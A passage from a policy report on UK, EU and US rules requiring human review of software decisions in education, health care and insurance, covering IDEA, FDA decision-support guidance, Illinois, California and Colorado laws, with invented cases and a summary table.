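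Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* notes that British law still sets strict limits for health data and other sensitive information. Sami's plan depends partly on a psychologist's report about his language disorder, so the result is much the same as in the EU. The teacher's 20 seconds are unlikely to count as meaningful involvement, because she looked at none of the data the software used to evaluate Sami. The school may not let the software decide unless it has explicit consent, or both a suitable law and a substantial public interest.

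EU and UK rules differ more when a pupil's plan uses no health data. Suppose software gives a girl two hours of reading support based only on her test scores, and her teacher approves this in 20 seconds. In the EU, the school would need one of the three exceptions. In the UK, it could probably let the software decide if it provided the four safeguards.

Those safeguards protect her only if someone uses them. The 2025 Act requires the ICO to take into account that children may be less aware of risks and of their rights. A British school that relies on the looser rule should contact the parents itself, tell them in plain language that software set the hours, and name a person who can change them.

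## United States rules for health care and schools

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions comparable to Article 22 of the GDPR. Schools and clinics follow laws on education, disability, medical products and insurance, many of which predate the software. A few states have added rules that mention AI directly. States can also loosen their rules for a trial, as Utah did for its acne pilot.

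### Who decides a pupil's education plan

In this invented case, Theo is eight, has cerebral palsy and speaks through a tablet. His teacher uses district-approved software to draft his IEP, and the draft cuts his speech therapy from 90 minutes a week to 45. She corrects two dates and signs the draft on Monday. His parents come to the IEP meeting on Thursday.

She cannot approve the plan for the whole team by signing the draft. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal law behind IEPs, the team that develops the plan includes the parents, a special education teacher, usually a general education teacher, someone who can explain what test results mean for teaching, and a district representative who knows what services are available. Theo can attend if appropriate. Her signature shows the others that a qualified person vouches for the draft and whom to ask about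 it.

Staff may bring a draft to the meeting, but they may not decide the outcome in advance. The US Department of Education advised schools, when it issued its current regulations in 2006, to make clear to parents that a draft contains only preliminary recommendations. In Deal v. Hamilton County (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee district that had effectively decided to refuse an intensive programme for an autistic boy before his parents could argue for it. If Theo's district had told staff to keep whatever hours the software recommends, Thursday's meeting would have the same fault, even if everyone listened politely.

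The plan must also suit the child. It has to describe Theo's present level and set measurable yearly goals, and the team must consider his strengths, his parents' concerns, his latest evaluation and how he communicates. In Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District (2017), the Supreme Court explained how ambitious a plan must be. Endrew was an autistic boy in Colorado whose school largely repeated the same goals from year to year. A lower court had accepted a plan that offered barely more than minimal benefit. The Supreme Court unanimously set a higher standard, requiring the school to reasonably design the plan so that the child can make progress "appropriate in light of the child's circumstances".

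That standard applies whether a person or software drafted the plan. The Court wrote that an IEP "is not a form document", so a school would struggle to defend the 80% target that kept appearing in the Georgetown tests unless it could show why 80% suited the pupil. The Court also expects school staff to be able to explain their decisions. The software's recommendation would not be enough to justify 45 minutes for Theo, so his teacher needs a reason specific to him, such as a test showing that he now needs less help.

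Before the cut takes effect, the school must send the parents a written notice. In it, the school must explain the change, list the evaluations, records and reports it relied on, and describe the other options it considered and why it rejected them. If Theo's teacher has not checked the draft against his file, she may discover that nothing in the file supports the cut when she writes the notice.

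After the yearly meeting, the school and parents can agree in writing to change a plan without meeting again. This is convenient for correcting a date but a poor way to approve a cut that software proposed, because the people most likely to spot a mistake never discuss it.

### How parents can challenge a plan

Parents who disagree can try mediation, which is voluntary and free for them. They also usually have two years from learning about the problem to ask for a due process hearing, in which an independent officer hears both sides. Either side can then go to court. The child normally stays in the current placement during a hearing or court case, so Theo would probably keep his 90 minutes.

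Parents usually have to prove their case at a hearing, because the Supreme Court held in Schaffer v. Weast (2005) that the burden falls on the side seeking a change. Some states put the burden on the school instead. Poor procedure alone is seldom enough to win. The hearing officer must also find that it interfered with the child's right to an appropriate education, significantly limited the parents' part in the decision, or deprived the child of educational benefit. Proof that the teacher approved the draft in 20 seconds would therefore not win the case by itself, but it would support an argument that nobody had considered Theo's needs.

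Parents can also complain to the state about something that happened in the past year, and the state normally has 60 days to decide. Any person or organisation can file a complaint, and it can cover many pupils at once, so this is the best route for a fault in the software. If a disability group noticed that one tool had cut speech therapy across a district, it could complain on behalf of children whose parents did not know software was involved.

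### Disability discrimination and student privacy

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid public schools to discriminate against pupils with disabilities. The Section 504 regulations also require a group to decide a pupil's placement, using several sources of information. The group must include people who know the pupil, understand the evaluation data and know the placement options. A school does not meet this requirement by having one teacher approve one tool's recommendation.

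In A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools (2025), the Supreme Court made these laws easier for pupils to use. Several lower courts had required pupils suing over their education to prove bad faith or gross misjudgement, and the Court rejected that requirement. Careless review rarely involves bad faith, so the change could matter here. To win damages, however, a family generally still has to show that the school was deliberately indifferent. A district that knew its software wrote weaker goals for pupils who do not speak, and kept using it anyway, would be more likely to owe damages than one that had never checked. This gives districts a reason not to check, so regulators have good reason to require it.

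The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally forbids schools from disclosing identifiable information from a pupil's records without written consent. A school may share records with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how the contractor uses them. A tool with a suitable district contract can qualify for this exception, but a teacher's personal chatbot account probably does not. If a teacher pastes a pupil's name and diagnosis into a personal account, checking the output afterwards does not undo the disclosure. Parents can inspect their child's records and ask the school to correct them, but they cannot sue under FERPA.

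### Decision support software in clinics

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this category. The FDA's final guidance on that exclusion dates from January 2026, according to its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts criticism of an earlier interpretation that the FDA published in 2022. The 2026 guidance is not binding, but it describes how the FDA intends to act.

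Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, gives four conditions for the exclusion:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
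4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Health professionals here include nurses, psychologists, and speech and occupational therapists. Software that makes such recommendations to patients or their carers does not qualify for the exclusion.

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth condition, the software or its labelling explain whom it is for, what information it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. The output should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies fails the condition because it does not provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows how the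 patient fits the guidelines and whether any expected information was missing.

The third condition normally requires the software to offer options. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules, provided the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. A professional should review, revise and finalise the plan. If the same software also analysed brain scans, the agency would regulate it as a device. Patients with cognitive impairment may be among the least able to notice a mistake in their own plan, so the professional's review is especially important.

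#### Being able to review is no proof of review

The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible and how its maker intends people to use it. If a tool for choosing depression treatments provides all the evidence that the FDA recommends, its legal status is the same whether a psychiatrist reads the two closest studies before deciding or accepts the first suggestion in ten seconds.

Experiments suggest the second clinic is plausible. The students who missed dangerous drugs had a drug reference built into their software, and the Greek teachers who left harsh marks too low could see which answers were right. The guidance says developers may sometimes need to test whether their design works for users, but sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch.

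In its guidance on automation bias, the FDA describes both commission and omission errors and explains that the bias gets worse when people must act urgently. The agency therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device. Examples include sepsis alarms and software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. But clinicians can be short of time even when the patient's condition is not urgent. A therapist with 40 routine plans to approve before lunch may have less time for each plan than an emergency doctor has for a patient.

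The condition is still worth having, because nobody can properly check a recommendation whose basis is hidden. It also spares simple tools, such as warnings about drug interactions, from device rules that could delay them. A developer could test more convincingly whether its software meets the condition by giving 30 clinicians ten cases each, three of them with a wrong recommendation, and as much time as they would have at work. If they caught only 25 of the 90 errors, the evidence on the screen would clearly not be enough. The FDA has probably not examined software that falls outside the device rules, so a clinic that buys it must rely mainly on its own reviewers to catch errors.

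### Discrimination by patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and many clinics. A 2024 rule (45 CFR 92.210) applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper checklists as well as AI. An organisation must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with both duties.

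The rule is closer to an audit and does not require a person to check each output. An audit suits faults that appear only across many patients. The rule's weakness is its focus on inputs. A tool that never uses disability as an input might still rate wheelchair users as unlikely to benefit from therapy because they missed appointments at a clinic that had no ramp. The general ban on discrimination could cover that harm, but a clinic that only reads the list of inputs would not find it, so comparing results between groups is a better check.

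### Therapy plans in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed professionals in mental health care from letting AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans unless they review and approve them. The bill became law on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) page. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

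The act also prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or mental states, or communicating with clients therapeutically, which includes working with them on their goals. A counsellor in Chicago can therefore use software to draft a treatment plan that she then corrects, but she cannot have a chatbot discuss the plan with the client. She needs the client's written consent before software records or transcribes a session to help with her notes.

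The act is harder to apply to replies that AI drafts for clients. It allows AI to draft messages about practical matters such as appointments, provided they contain no therapeutic advice. It allows other support only if it involves no therapeutic communication. On a cautious reading, a counsellor may not use AI to draft a comforting reply to an anxious client, even if she edits every word before sending it. She could argue that she, not the software, is communicating with the client because she sends the message, but the act's wording makes that argument risky.

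Coverage depends on the professional and the service. The act lists psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several others, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the rule on treatment plans does not mention psychiatrists. The act appears to cover a licensed social worker who provides therapy in a school, but it does not cover a speech therapist's pronunciation goals, because it concerns mental and behavioural health.

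The act makes the professional fully responsible for the software's outputs but does not define "review and approval". It sets no minimum time for review and does not require her to open the client's file or keep a record of changes. A clinic that wants to show that its reviews are real will have to keep its own case records.

### Insurers' decisions about care

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health plans to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software that assists must use the patient's own information and may not base its result solely on data about a group.

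This requires more than a signature. A doctor who refuses a request in a second or two, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did with batches of claims, cannot have considered the patient's history. But the law covers only decisions on medical necessity, so an insurer might argue that it refused a request for another reason, such as that the policy never covered the service. The law also generally doesn't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

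Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare's money, have their own federal rules, mainly 42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566. Since 2024, insurers have had to judge medical necessity from the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but that they cannot end care on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

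For a patient in a nursing home, this should mean that someone checks whether she can now climb her own stairs, even if the software predicted she would be ready to go home by Friday. The rules do not specify how long this check must take or how often reviewers should disagree with the software. Someone has to make the first appeal, and few patients do. If the insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

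### California's definition of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency has also written general rules for automated decisions. The state approved them in September 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* page. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

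The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses software to make a significant decision, for example about education or health care, without human involvement. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

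California's test depends on the reviewer's actions, unlike the FDA's fourth condition, which depends on what the software lets the reviewer do. If an admissions officer at a private college approves the software's rejections without opening the applications, she is not involved in California's sense, even if she could easily have opened them.

If no person is involved in the decision, the business must tell people about the software in advance, explain its logic and result on request, and let them opt out. The business can offer an appeal to a person instead of the opt-out if the appeal meets the agency's conditions. None of this applies if a person is involved in the decision, so a business has a reason to provide a real reviewer, but also to exaggerate what its reviewer does. An applicant who never hears about the software is unlikely to expose the exaggeration.

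The agency's first proposal would also have covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. After businesses and others commented, the agency narrowed the proposal to simplify compliance and bring it closer to laws elsewhere. It also removed insurance from the list of significant decisions and dropped a requirement to notify people of adverse ones. The agency may revisit its definitions of covered software and significant decisions.

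Few of the schools and clinics in this report will have to follow these rules. California's privacy law generally does not apply to non-profit organisations or government agencies, as the California Privacy Protection Agency notes, so it does not cover public schools. It also exempts much of the medical information that health privacy laws already protect.

### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state postponed its start date from February to June 2026, and the law then faced a federal lawsuit. The attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News (2026) that the old one "was pretty aggressive".

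Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers software that materially influences important decisions in areas such as education, health care and insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask the organisation to correct wrong data and provide "meaningful human review".

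The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and know enough about the software's purpose, limits and main factors to understand its output. The reviewer must also consider any relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output".

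That last requirement comes close to banning automation bias. As under the EU's AI Act, a pattern of decisions would be better evidence of a breach than a single case. The law requires organisations to keep records of their compliance for at least three years, which could help an investigator find such a pattern.

The law has wide exceptions. An organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it may argue that a proper review costs too much. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees, or to health providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except when those providers and insurers make decisions about employment. Schools covered by FERPA can use their existing procedures for records and appeals if parents have a reasonable way to request corrections and reconsideration.

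If Theo lived in Colorado, halving his speech therapy would probably count as an adverse outcome, and software that recommended the cut would have influenced it. His parents could ask for reconsideration, but this would add little to what IDEA already gives them. Software that only adapts classroom exercises would usually fall outside Colorado's law. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 an organisation will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts, if it can be corrected.

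Colorado published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the Colorado law and California's duties on automated decisions begin on the same day. A company that operates in both states will have to train its reviewers for two different definitions.

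### Who must review, when and with what power

| Rule | Applies from | Who reviews | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | In force | The IEP team, including the parents | Before the plan takes effect, and at least once a year | The team can change any part, and parents can challenge the result |
| Section 504 | In force | A group that knows the child, the data and the options | Before the school decides on a placement | The group decides the placement |
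| FDA guidance on decision support | January 2026, not binding | A health professional must be able to review, but the guidance does not check that she does | Before she acts on a recommendation | Her own judgement decides |
| Section 1557 rule on patient care tools | May 2025 | The health organisation reviews its tools, not each output | Continuously | It must reduce the risk of discrimination |
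| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | A licensed mental health professional | Before using an AI treatment plan | She can approve, change or reject it |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | January 2025 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Before a health plan denies, delays or changes care as not medically necessary | Only that person can make the decision |
| Medicare Advantage rules | 2024 | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise | Before the insurer refuses care as not medically necessary | The reviewer can approve the care |
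| California automated-decision rules | January 2027 | Nobody has to, but without a reviewer the business owes people notice, an explanation and an opt-out or appeal | Before the decision | A reviewer counts only if she can change the decision |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027, unless a court delays it | A trained person whom the organisation chooses | After an adverse outcome, if the person affected asks | The reviewer can approve, modify or override the decision |
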